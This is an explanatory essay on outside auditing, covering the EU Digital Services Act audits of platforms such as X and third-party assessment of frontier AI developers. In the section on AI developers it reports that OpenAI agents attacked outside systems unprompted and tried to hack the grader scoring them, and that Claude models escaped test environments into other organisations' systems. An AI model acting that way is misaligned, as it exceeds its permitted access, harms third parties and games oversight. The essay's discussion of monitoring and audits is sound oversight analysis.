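In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X said that CCDH had collected data in breach of X's terms of service and had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech, and X appealed. X had not sued for defamation, so the court didn't have to decide whether CCDH's findings were true.

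Withdrawing data can affect many researchers at once. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and its owner, Elon Musk, said bots and scammers were abusing it. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to track popular posts. Meta said its replacement, the Meta Content Library, gave a more complete picture. The library did include more data, but most commercial news organisations could not use it, so Meta's reason doesn't explain why it closed the older tool.

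In 2020, a US federal court ruled that researchers would not commit a crime under the main anti-hacking law by creating fake profiles to test for hiring discrimination, even if this broke a website's terms. But a firm can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Large platforms in the EU must reply formally to their auditors, but elsewhere a firm can usually ignore a finding.

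### Resolving a discrepancy

If the firm and the auditor both want to know why their results differ, they can reproduce the discrepancy and then change one thing at a time, as engineers do to find a fault.

1. **Compare the claims.** Each side writes down the product, version, settings, data and measure it used. If the measures differ, they calculate both measures from the same results. In the COMPAS dispute, this would have shown that the main figures were compatible.
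2. **Preserve the evidence.** The firm keeps the version that the auditor tested. Both sides share their inputs and raw answers, or give them to a third party if they are confidential.
3. **Repeat the auditor's test exactly.** If the system's answers vary by chance, they run it several times. If the result still doesn't recur, someone made a mistake, the version isn't really the same, or the firm altered its answers.
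4. **Repeat the firm's test exactly.** The firm's own figure may also be wrong, and Amazon's critics never had the chance to check its 12,000 photos.
5. **Change one thing at a time.** Starting from the auditor's test, they switch to the firm's version, then its settings, then its data, and record the result after each change.
6. **Find out what customers do.** Logs or a survey can show which versions and settings people really use.

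The order of the changes can affect how much each one seems to matter. Suppose that an auditor tests an old version of a face analysis product, counts every answer, and finds an error rate of 30% for one group. The firm tests the new version, counts only answers with at least 99% confidence, and finds 2%. They then run the other two combinations on the same photos:

| | Every answer | Only answers with at least 99% confidence |
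|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30% | 10% |
| New version | 12% | 2% |

If the auditor and the firm change the version first, the update seems to remove 18 points of error and the threshold 10. If they change the threshold first, the threshold seems to remove 20 points and the update only 8. They should publish the error rates for all four combinations of version and threshold, along with the share of faces that the threshold excludes. If most customers use the new version without a threshold, the most relevant error rate is 12%, which neither side originally reported.

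Each further difference doubles the number of combinations to test, so four differences, as in the FrontierMath case, would require 16 tests. That is practical for software that answers in seconds, but may be too expensive for a model that needs a lot of computing power for each problem. In that case, the two sides could begin with the difference the firm considers most important and stop once they had explained most of the discrepancy.

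If the firm refuses to take part or has deleted the old version, the auditor should publish the original result with its date, version and settings, and report the firm's explanation as untested.

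## Audits that firms must answer in public: the EU's platform rules

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to publish a reply to every recommendation from their auditors, explaining what they will do or justifying doing nothing. The audits cover matters such as illegal content, advertising and the safety of children. Platforms and search engines use algorithms for much of their work in these areas, such as ranking posts, choosing ads and removing content.

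The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By 2025 it covered 25 services, including Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and Wikipedia. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DSA against these services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The yearly audit

Article 37 of the DSA requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the firm's expense. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the details:

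1. **The firm chooses an auditor.** It must check that the auditor is independent and has the right expertise. It should avoid one that has advised it on complying with the DSA, but it may use the company that audits its accounts.
2. **They sign a contract.** This lists the obligations to audit, the timetable and a way to settle disputes. The auditor attaches it to the report.
3. **The firm provides access.** It describes its internal checks and benchmarks, and gives the auditor the necessary data, systems, premises and staff. It may not influence the auditor's methods or samples.
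4. **The auditor gathers evidence.** It examines the firm's internal checks and its compliance with each obligation. Where it has reasonable doubts, it must also run tests, including tests of algorithms.
5. **The auditor reaches its conclusions.** For each obligation, the conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor then combines them into an overall opinion, and one negative conclusion is enough to make that opinion negative.
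6. **The firm replies.** If the opinion isn't positive, the firm has a month to write an "audit implementation report". For each recommendation, it gives its plans and a timetable, or its reasons for refusing and any alternative measures.

Each conclusion requires "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. An auditor that can't reach that level must explain why.

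Firms must publish the audit report and their reply, but may remove confidential information. They simultaneously publish their own assessment of the risks their service creates. X censored parts of its published assessment, and the Commission refused a request to release the document. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, rejected the Commission's argument that it could presume such a document confidential to protect the audit. In May 2026 she confirmed a finding of maladministration, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

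### Mostly positive conclusions, mostly negative opinions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. It gives the overall opinions for 2024 only as percentages, which correspond to the numbers below.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall opinions** | | |
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
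| No opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Total services | 19 | 23 |
| **Conclusions on individual obligations** | | |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

A single negative conclusion is enough for a service to fail overall, so most services can fail while meeting most of their obligations. A platform with one fault gets the same overall opinion as a platform with twenty. KPMG lists about 80 obligations that can apply to a social media platform. If each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, more than 99% of such platforms would fail overall. With a 1% chance, 55% would still fail.

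Auditors also don't always follow the rule for combining conclusions into an overall opinion. KPMG reports that X received a negative overall opinion in 2025 despite having no negative conclusions, because of the number of Commission investigations into it. In 2024, every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). Under the regulation, the two services without an overall opinion should therefore have received a negative one.

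The rise from 72% to 79% is weak evidence that platforms improved. The three shares add up to 100% in each year, so they seem to leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. The 2025 figures also include four new services, including Stripchat, the only one with a fully positive opinion.

KPMG's counting method can also exaggerate changes. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of any service in 2025. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the DSA, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every obligation in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

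KPMG sells these audits, and its customers include TikTok. KPMG, EY and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits between them. Anyone can check KPMG's figures against the published reports, but the company has a commercial interest in describing the results as a "steady improvement".

Some obligations became harder to meet, or auditors became stricter about them. For example, when someone reports illegal content, a platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how to challenge the decision. The share of negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%.

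### Platforms' own benchmarks

The DSA often uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them. The auditor has to base its criteria on the benchmarks the firm uses to monitor its own compliance. If the firm meets these benchmarks but the auditor has reservations about them, the introductory text of the regulation calls for a conclusion of "positive with comments", not "negative".

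*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel's essay for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam, describes EY's first audit of Facebook. Facebook had defined a "timely" response to a complaint as one within 72 hours. It had defined "frequently" posting clearly illegal content as seven rule violations in a year, after which it would block the user's content in the relevant country for 24 hours. EY had agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which it called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate.

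If one platform defines a "timely" answer to users as one given within three days, and another allows three weeks, both can receive a positive conclusion by meeting their own deadlines.

Holznagel argues that auditors may use a firm's measurements but not its interpretation of the law, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the DSA itself. This reading fits the audit's purpose, but the regulation's introductory text gives some support for deferring to the firm. Auditors who interpreted the law for themselves would also reach different answers from one another. Holznagel accepts this and thinks competing interpretations could help settle what the law requires.

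EY's approach may also have led it to miss obvious faults. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling (tracking a user's behaviour and characteristics). Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't keep this setting on after users chose it, but EY didn't mention the problem.

Publishing the benchmarks is still useful. Regulators and users can now see that Facebook allows seven violations, and can argue for a lower number.

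### Obligations under investigation

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was investigating the company. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. EY explained that the Commission might have important evidence that EY had not seen.

In another DSA Observatory essay, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, Albert traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. He suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

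The regulation allows an auditor to withhold a conclusion when it lacks enough evidence. But Holznagel points out that the DSA makes no exception for obligations under investigation, and that EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor can never rule out that someone else has contrary evidence. The regulation also requires auditors to do more testing when outside information gives them reasonable doubts, and a Commission investigation seems a good reason for doubt.

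Investigations and appeals can last for years. If auditors wait for them to finish, the public will learn less about the obligations that most concern the regulator than about the others.

### How auditors examined algorithms

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked three rules about algorithms in the first round of audits, using the public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It records the auditors' methods, evidence and conclusions for each rule.

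| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, but didn't report the size of the effect | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to find | Could not confirm that the settings had worked throughout the period |
| No ads based on profiling for users known to be minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in separating minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users had stated; Meta showed no ads to those it identified as minors | Gave no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors because of an investigation |
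| No ads targeted using sensitive data, such as health or political views | Found that advertisers could choose only from approved targeting options | Noted that the "data controller" was contractually responsible for the data in an advertiser's campaign | Tested whether the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence about TikTok's settings and gave a negative conclusion, though under the regulation too little evidence would normally mean no conclusion at all. YouTube received positive conclusions without published figures to support them. If this pattern is common, an auditor that is open about the limits of its work makes its client look worse.

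The tests for sensitive data were also narrow. A keyword filter might block an ad that mentions diabetes, but it wouldn't stop an advertiser from targeting people who watch videos about glucose monitors.

EY's report on YouTube expressly gave no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte, and calls this a white flag. The regulation requires auditors to examine algorithms that bear on an obligation, so an audit with such a general disclaimer omits much of what readers would expect it to cover.

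Solarova and colleagues propose using simulated users. For example, an auditor could create accounts that have the same interests and differ only in their stated age, then check whether the ads shown to the younger users reflect those interests. The auditor could repeat the test throughout the year, which would also help because the algorithms keep changing. The test wouldn't show how well the platform identifies children who lie about their age, since the auditor would have stated each account's age.

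The study used only the public reports, which leave out confidential annexes, so the auditors may have done more than those reports describe. It also excluded X, whose auditor took a different approach from the others.

### X's first audit

X hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI reached conclusions on X's duties to assess and reduce risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content, even though the Commission was already investigating how X had handled them. Albert notes that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on these duties.

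X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) reproduces FTI's findings. FTI had seen no evidence that X carried out its risk assessments "in a robust and effective way". X judged its safeguards by how much harmful content its own systems missed and users reported, and FTI found no other measure of the safeguards' effectiveness. X also accepted users' stated ages unless it had evidence to the contrary.

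Albert adds that X left borderline posts up but showed them to fewer people, and counted this policy only as a safeguard. FTI wanted X to consider that leaving the posts up could also create risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks related to its use of data but failed to produce it.

FTI's report had faults of its own. FTI found that X had not complied with the deadline for its first risk assessment, but gave it a conclusion of "positive with comments", a grade meant for firms that comply. It also gave X a negative conclusion for not checking whether posts illegal in one EU country were illegal in others. FTI then conceded that such checks could conflict with other parts of the DSA, and recommended that the Commission and the platforms discuss the problem.

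### What X accepted and refused

X's reply covers 37 of FTI's findings. The table gives examples of each kind of response.

| FTI's recommendation | X's response |
|---|---|
| **Accepted** | |
| Publish the grounds for users' complaints and the safeguards on automated moderation | Will add them to its next transparency report |
| Report the accuracy of moderation in each EU language | Will do so, but questions the need to list moderators' qualifications |
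| Label all reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must handle first | Will label them automatically |
| **Partly accepted** | |
| Explain users' remedies in the summary of its terms and in its help pages | Will change the summary, but says the help pages already explain them |
| Explain more clearly why users see an ad, and list more of the targeting criteria | Will remove the word "might" where it doesn't apply, but says it already lists the criteria |
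| Use a full month of data to identify people who submit many baseless reports | Will review reports monthly, but calls a one-month deadline arbitrary |
| **Refused** | |
| Apply the rules consistently to accounts with many followers | Says context matters, and posts from these accounts spread further |
| Email advertisers when it restricts their ads | Says the law doesn't require email, and advertisers often check its ad tool |
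| Verify users' ages | Says few users are minors, the DSA doesn't require extra personal data for this, and Commission guidance is coming |
| Assess the risks of each recommender system, and measure whether safeguards work | Will wait for the Commission's decision |
| Let people search the ad library across several countries at once | Will wait for the Commission's decision |

Albert writes that X "simply ignored" FTI's recommendations on assessing and reducing risks. X did the same with those on the ad library but accepted many others, mostly about reporting, notices and internal procedures. It was less willing to change how it treats popular accounts or checks users' ages.

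Some of the refusals are reasonable. For example, an auditor shouldn't demand emails if the law accepts any adequate notice. X also said that more experienced staff review complaints involving popular accounts, under the same policies as for everyone else. But FTI had been unable to verify that the criteria were the same, and X offered no new evidence.

X also declined to change how it handles complaints about high-profile accounts, partly because its auditor, FTI, had reached the lenient conclusion of "positive with comments". Firms may therefore treat recommendations that come with this grade as optional.

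The Commission's investigation is a weaker excuse. X used nearly the same paragraph to refuse the recommendations on risk assessment, safeguards and the ad library, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. That could justify delaying an expensive redesign, but the Commission seems unlikely to object to a better search tool or to X measuring whether its safeguards work.

Firms can also overstate how complete a fix is in their replies. X's help page hid the form for reporting illegal content, and FTI had asked X to correct the page in the languages of all EU member states. X reported that it had solved the problem and that compliance was "immediately observable", but it listed corrected pages in only seven languages, while the EU has 24 official languages.

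Other firms publish replies too. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to recommendations on some of the same subjects, including trusted flaggers, risk assessment and the summary of the company's terms.

### The change of auditor

For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm. Of the 19 services in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. BDO reached no conclusion on ten obligations under investigation and made no recommendations at all. X (2025) quotes BDO as saying it had not obtained enough documentation of the reasons for the Commission's proceedings. According to X, the overall opinion would have been "positive with comments" without those ten obligations.

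The table compares the two audits. X's reply doesn't list the positive conclusions individually, so those in the last column are inferred from the conclusions it does list and from KPMG's summary.

| Obligation | FTI, 2024 | X's reply to FTI | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks from the service's design and algorithms | Negative | Refused | No conclusion |
| Reduce those risks | Negative | Refused | No conclusion |
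| Keep a searchable ad library | Positive with comments | Refused | No conclusion |
| Protect minors | Negative | Refused | Positive |
| Publish complete transparency reports | Negative | Accepted | Positive |
| Suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content | Positive with comments | Accepted | Positive with comments |

X's reply gave no reason for changing auditors. Albert thinks X chose BDO because it could expect BDO to withhold conclusions, since BDO belonged to the industry group that recommended withholding them. The timing is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it. The DSA allows firms to change auditors, and other EU rules require them to do so periodically to protect independence. If auditors had been assigned at random, X could not have chosen its own, and there would have been no reason to suspect its motive.

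The better grades may partly reflect real improvements, especially in the transparency reports, which X had promised to change. The result on minors is harder to explain, since X had refused to verify ages and planned to wait for guidance. The Commission published its guidelines on 14 July 2025, two weeks after BDO's audit period ended. Under those guidelines, asking users their age isn't enough.

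BDO's work on suspensions was also limited. It checked only the design of X's process because it had observed no case during the ten months when the duty to suspend users applied. Some users on a platform of that size probably did post clearly illegal content frequently, so X may have set a high threshold or failed to identify the cases. The absence of cases is therefore a reason to test the system that detects them.

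### The Commission's decision

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It found that X's verification badges misled users and that its ad library lacked essential information and was hard to access. It also found obstacles to researchers' access to data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The investigation into how X assesses and reduces risks to society was still open then, two years after it began.

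FTI's audit was more lenient about X's ad library than the Commission was. FTI found the library "overly challenging for the average user" to search, but still concluded that X complied, with comments. X seems to have used an audit in its defence, since part of the European Commission's (2026) published decision on the library addresses a claim about "the conclusions of the independent audit". A lenient conclusion may therefore reassure the public and also give a firm something to cite when a regulator accuses it of breaking the law.

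In 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems. An outside auditor will check the changes, and this time X must carry out every recommendation, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan*. In June the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had judged X's proposed audit measures insufficient. The Commission then clarified several points X must consider and gave it six months to implement the plan.

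### The third round

Platforms published the first two rounds of reports in late 2024 and late 2025, and the third was due in late 2026. Gjorgjiev and colleagues, who work for KPMG, expected auditors in the third round to also check whether platforms that had signed the EU's code of conduct on disinformation were keeping their commitments, and whether platforms were following new rules on giving approved researchers access to data.

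The guidelines on minors could also give auditors a benchmark that the platforms didn't write. They aren't binding, but Gjorgjiev and colleagues suggest that platforms could follow them or explain why not. A platform that still relied on users' stated ages would then have to defend that choice, and its auditor could use the guidelines to challenge the defense.

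## Outside assessment of the leading AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models have mostly been free to decide whether to allow outside assessment, and on what terms, whereas the EU's largest online platforms have to accept an audit every year and reply to it in public. By early December 2026, Illinois seemed to be the only US state that had made yearly outside audits of these AI companies compulsory, and Congress had not passed a federal equivalent.

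### Two reviews of OpenAI

OpenAI has responded publicly to at least two outside reviews. In 2025, after a review of its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, it listed which recommendations it had adopted and which it had declined. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI explained that month in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

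The 2025 list is useful because it includes the recommendations the company refused. A count of adopted recommendations can make a developer look responsive even if it accepts ten easy ones and declines the one that would delay a release. The review also had to influence the release itself, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

The change in monitoring is easier to verify, because a later assessor could check the logs for whether the monitor covers every run. Wider coverage doesn't prove that the monitor catches more misbehaviour. Someone would have to test that by planting examples and counting how many it missed.

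### What the two sides have to agree

Before an assessment starts, the developer and the assessor have to agree on when it happens, which model version it covers, what it examines, who pays, what the developer may cut from the report, and whether the assessor may publish.

Timing favours the developer, which often has a release date in mind and loses money if the assessment runs late. Starting earlier gives the assessors more time, but the developer may keep training the model after they finish. The public version of OpenAI's o3, for example, was a different model from the one the ARC Prize Foundation had tested. An agreement can address this by letting the assessors briefly retest the final version.

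The scope of audits has become more contentious because some of the worst recent incidents happened before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems. An assessor who receives only the finished model would be too late to prevent such incidents.

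Even with a wide scope, the assessor has to decide what to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise. In practice, the developer's own list of risks therefore has a lot of influence, because it is usually the only one ready when the work begins.

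It is difficult for an evaluator to be independent of a developer that pays it. Anthropic has proposed rules that would require each leading developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, according to The Decoder. Developers normally pay the evaluators they hire, so the rule presumably excludes the fee. The proposal also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient one. The proposal is notable because it would reduce Anthropic's own power to choose its evaluators.

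### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's essay, published on 12 September 2026, argues that AI companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable. To make any such promise verifiable, he wants each leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They would do three things:

- check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments
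- report incidents
- help assess whether models behave as intended, including by examining how the company trains them

Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Its evaluators were to have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. According to Krywko, the company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also called for legislation that would include them alongside separate testing and auditing.

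The proposal to have outside evaluators present all year has clear advantages over a few weeks of tests before each release. Evaluators can watch training runs in progress and ask engineers about odd results the same day. They are also more likely to notice when managers waive a check.

The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo called Amodei's view of what the work requires "extremely naive". The table shows the main objections that he and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards raised with Krywko, and how far the proposal meets them.

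| Objection | What the proposal offers | Does it answer the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors need access to people, and data alone isn't enough | Access like an employee's | Largely |
| Evaluators who work beside the staff will find it hard to criticise them | The right to publish findings | No, because they may soften the findings themselves |
| A company that can redact can hide what matters | A ban on redacting a finding only because it is unfavourable | Partly, because the company still applies the permitted reasons |
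| An audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team | A team of evaluators | Not unless the team is large and varied enough |

Giving evaluators more contact with staff makes it harder for them to stay independent. Replacing part of the team every year or two would help, as would having someone who doesn't work on site review its conclusions. Both measures would reduce the familiarity that makes embedded evaluators useful.

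A public report shouldn't explain how to defeat a model's safeguards, so Chiodo went too far in telling Krywko that a company that reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". But the permitted reasons for redaction are broad. If the evaluators learned from a company lawyer's email that managers had skipped a safety test to meet a launch date, the company could redact the email as legally privileged, and readers couldn't tell whether privilege was the real reason. An independent referee who read the full report could settle such disputes. Without a referee, the evaluators could state publicly whether the redactions had removed anything that affected their conclusions.

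Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But bank supervisors work for a public authority with legal powers, and a bank can't make them leave. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, but a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. Amodei seems aware of this, because he wants governments to require the same of other developers.

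The evaluators' third task could also compromise their independence. If they advise on how to train a model and later judge the result, they will be checking work they helped to design, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. To confirm that a company has slowed down, they would have to be confident that it had no large training run they didn't know about, which requires an AAL-3 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

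Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a more basic doubt about whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is leading the race that its chief executive wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Other companies have a reason to suspect rules that suit the leader. This supports having a government write the rules, but it has little bearing on whether embedded evaluators would work.

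### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. As Mascellino describes it, the two-page text sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy leading models:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
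2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

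The accord itself had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan and schedule for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
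| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they are required to have standards to audit against. Each company also writes its own standards, a weakness that let Facebook define a "timely" reply for its auditor. Starting early could still help if the auditors object to vague or easy standards before the companies adopt them.

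The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. Under the four layers, the auditor's report goes to the board, not to a regulator or the public, so a company could meet every deadline while outsiders learned only that it had hired an auditor. The accord's strongest feature is probably the board committee, because directors can order changes that an outside assessor can only recommend. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

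### State laws

Three states passed laws on outside AI auditors in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of these, so it has an interest in presenting them as a success.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires the leading developers to have an independent audit every year. It also sets rules on what the auditor can see, how long developers must keep the results and what they must publish. Developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and update it every year.

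California started by regulating auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. As the coalition describes them, neither law requires developers to commission audits. A register would make it easier to find auditors and to remove dishonest ones, but official approval alone didn't keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

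Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to study how to license verification organisations and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider that legislation in early 2027.

A state that starts by building up a supply of auditors may have qualified people ready when audits become compulsory. Requiring audits first creates demand immediately, but companies may have to choose from a handful of assessors who already work for them. Illinois will be the first test of whether the supply of auditors catches up with that demand.

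### The federal bill

The most detailed American proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two separate audits. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and larger companies would have more duties.

| | Yearly compliance audit | Ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered (totals over three years) | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
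| Who does it | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the company | A verifier licensed by the US Department of Commerce |
| Question | Has the company substantially followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's safeguards good enough? |
| Frequency | Once a year | At least every six months |

The largest companies would need both an audit of whether they follow their frameworks and a second audit of whether their safeguards are adequate. The distinction matters because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. The bill would reduce this problem by having the department set minimum requirements for frameworks, but only the second audit would assess adequacy.

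The bill's definition makes it very hard to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% would calculate an expected damage of $50 billion and pass the model, while one who puts it at 12% would calculate $120 billion and fail it. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to say which verifier is right, and the company will probably supply the estimate of the benefits. Many people would also object to a 5% chance of catastrophe whatever the benefits.

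The procedure is stronger than the criterion. The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't bury a bad one. What follows has a fixed timetable:

1. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
2. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
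3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes the report with any redactions.

The second step improves on the EU's platform rules, under which X could declare a problem solved without its auditor commenting on the claim. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must also alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model's development or use. The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally.

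The public would see less than the government. The FRONTIER Act requires publication of the regular reports, but not of the company's reply, the verifier's opinion on that reply, or the urgent reports that verifiers must file when an earlier conclusion no longer holds. A favourable report could therefore stay on a company's website after the verifier had told the government it was out of date. Requiring the company to post a notice beside the old report would fix this without revealing anything sensitive.

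The bill handles redactions better than Amodei's proposal does. The company has to describe and justify each one, and the Department of Commerce can read the full report and decide whether a redaction is too broad. But only federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask for that review, which leaves out the verifier, who knows best what is missing.

Companies would still choose and pay their auditors, but payment for the yearly audit could not depend on the result. For licensed verifiers, the department would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and it could order a further assessment to reproduce earlier findings. This resembles the re-checking in Gujarat, but without the random assignment used there.

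A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the weakness and recommended a proper fix. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict that most private auditors lack. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The state laws cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, which compared them with an earlier draft that had the same daily maximum. For a company that has spent $10 billion on AI, only the daily penalty is likely to matter.

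### Where each rule stands

The federal bill grew out of that earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released in June 2026. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, possibly including the one in Illinois (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. The FRONTIER Act followed in July as a stand-alone bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its sponsors still present uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

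The EU is less strict with AI developers than with platforms. Developers can choose to follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models should bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions that include failing to find a qualified one. Because few evaluators are available, developers may be able to use that exception often.

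| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Must developers have an outside audit? | Main question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yes, every year | Whether there are enough independent auditors |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | No | What standards the working groups will choose |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | No, it orders a study | Whether the state will license verifiers |
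| Federal FRONTIER Act | In the House since July, with no sign of further progress | It would require one | Whether Congress will pass it, and what the detailed rules would be |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Expected of signatories with the riskiest models, with exceptions | How often developers will use the exceptions |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Promised, with auditors hired by 31 December | What the auditors will check, and who will see the results |

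The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Protection from liability

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. People could sue only over a death or serious injury, and would have to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused it. A business that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack couldn't sue, even if the verifier had lied in its report. The government could still revoke the verifier's licence.

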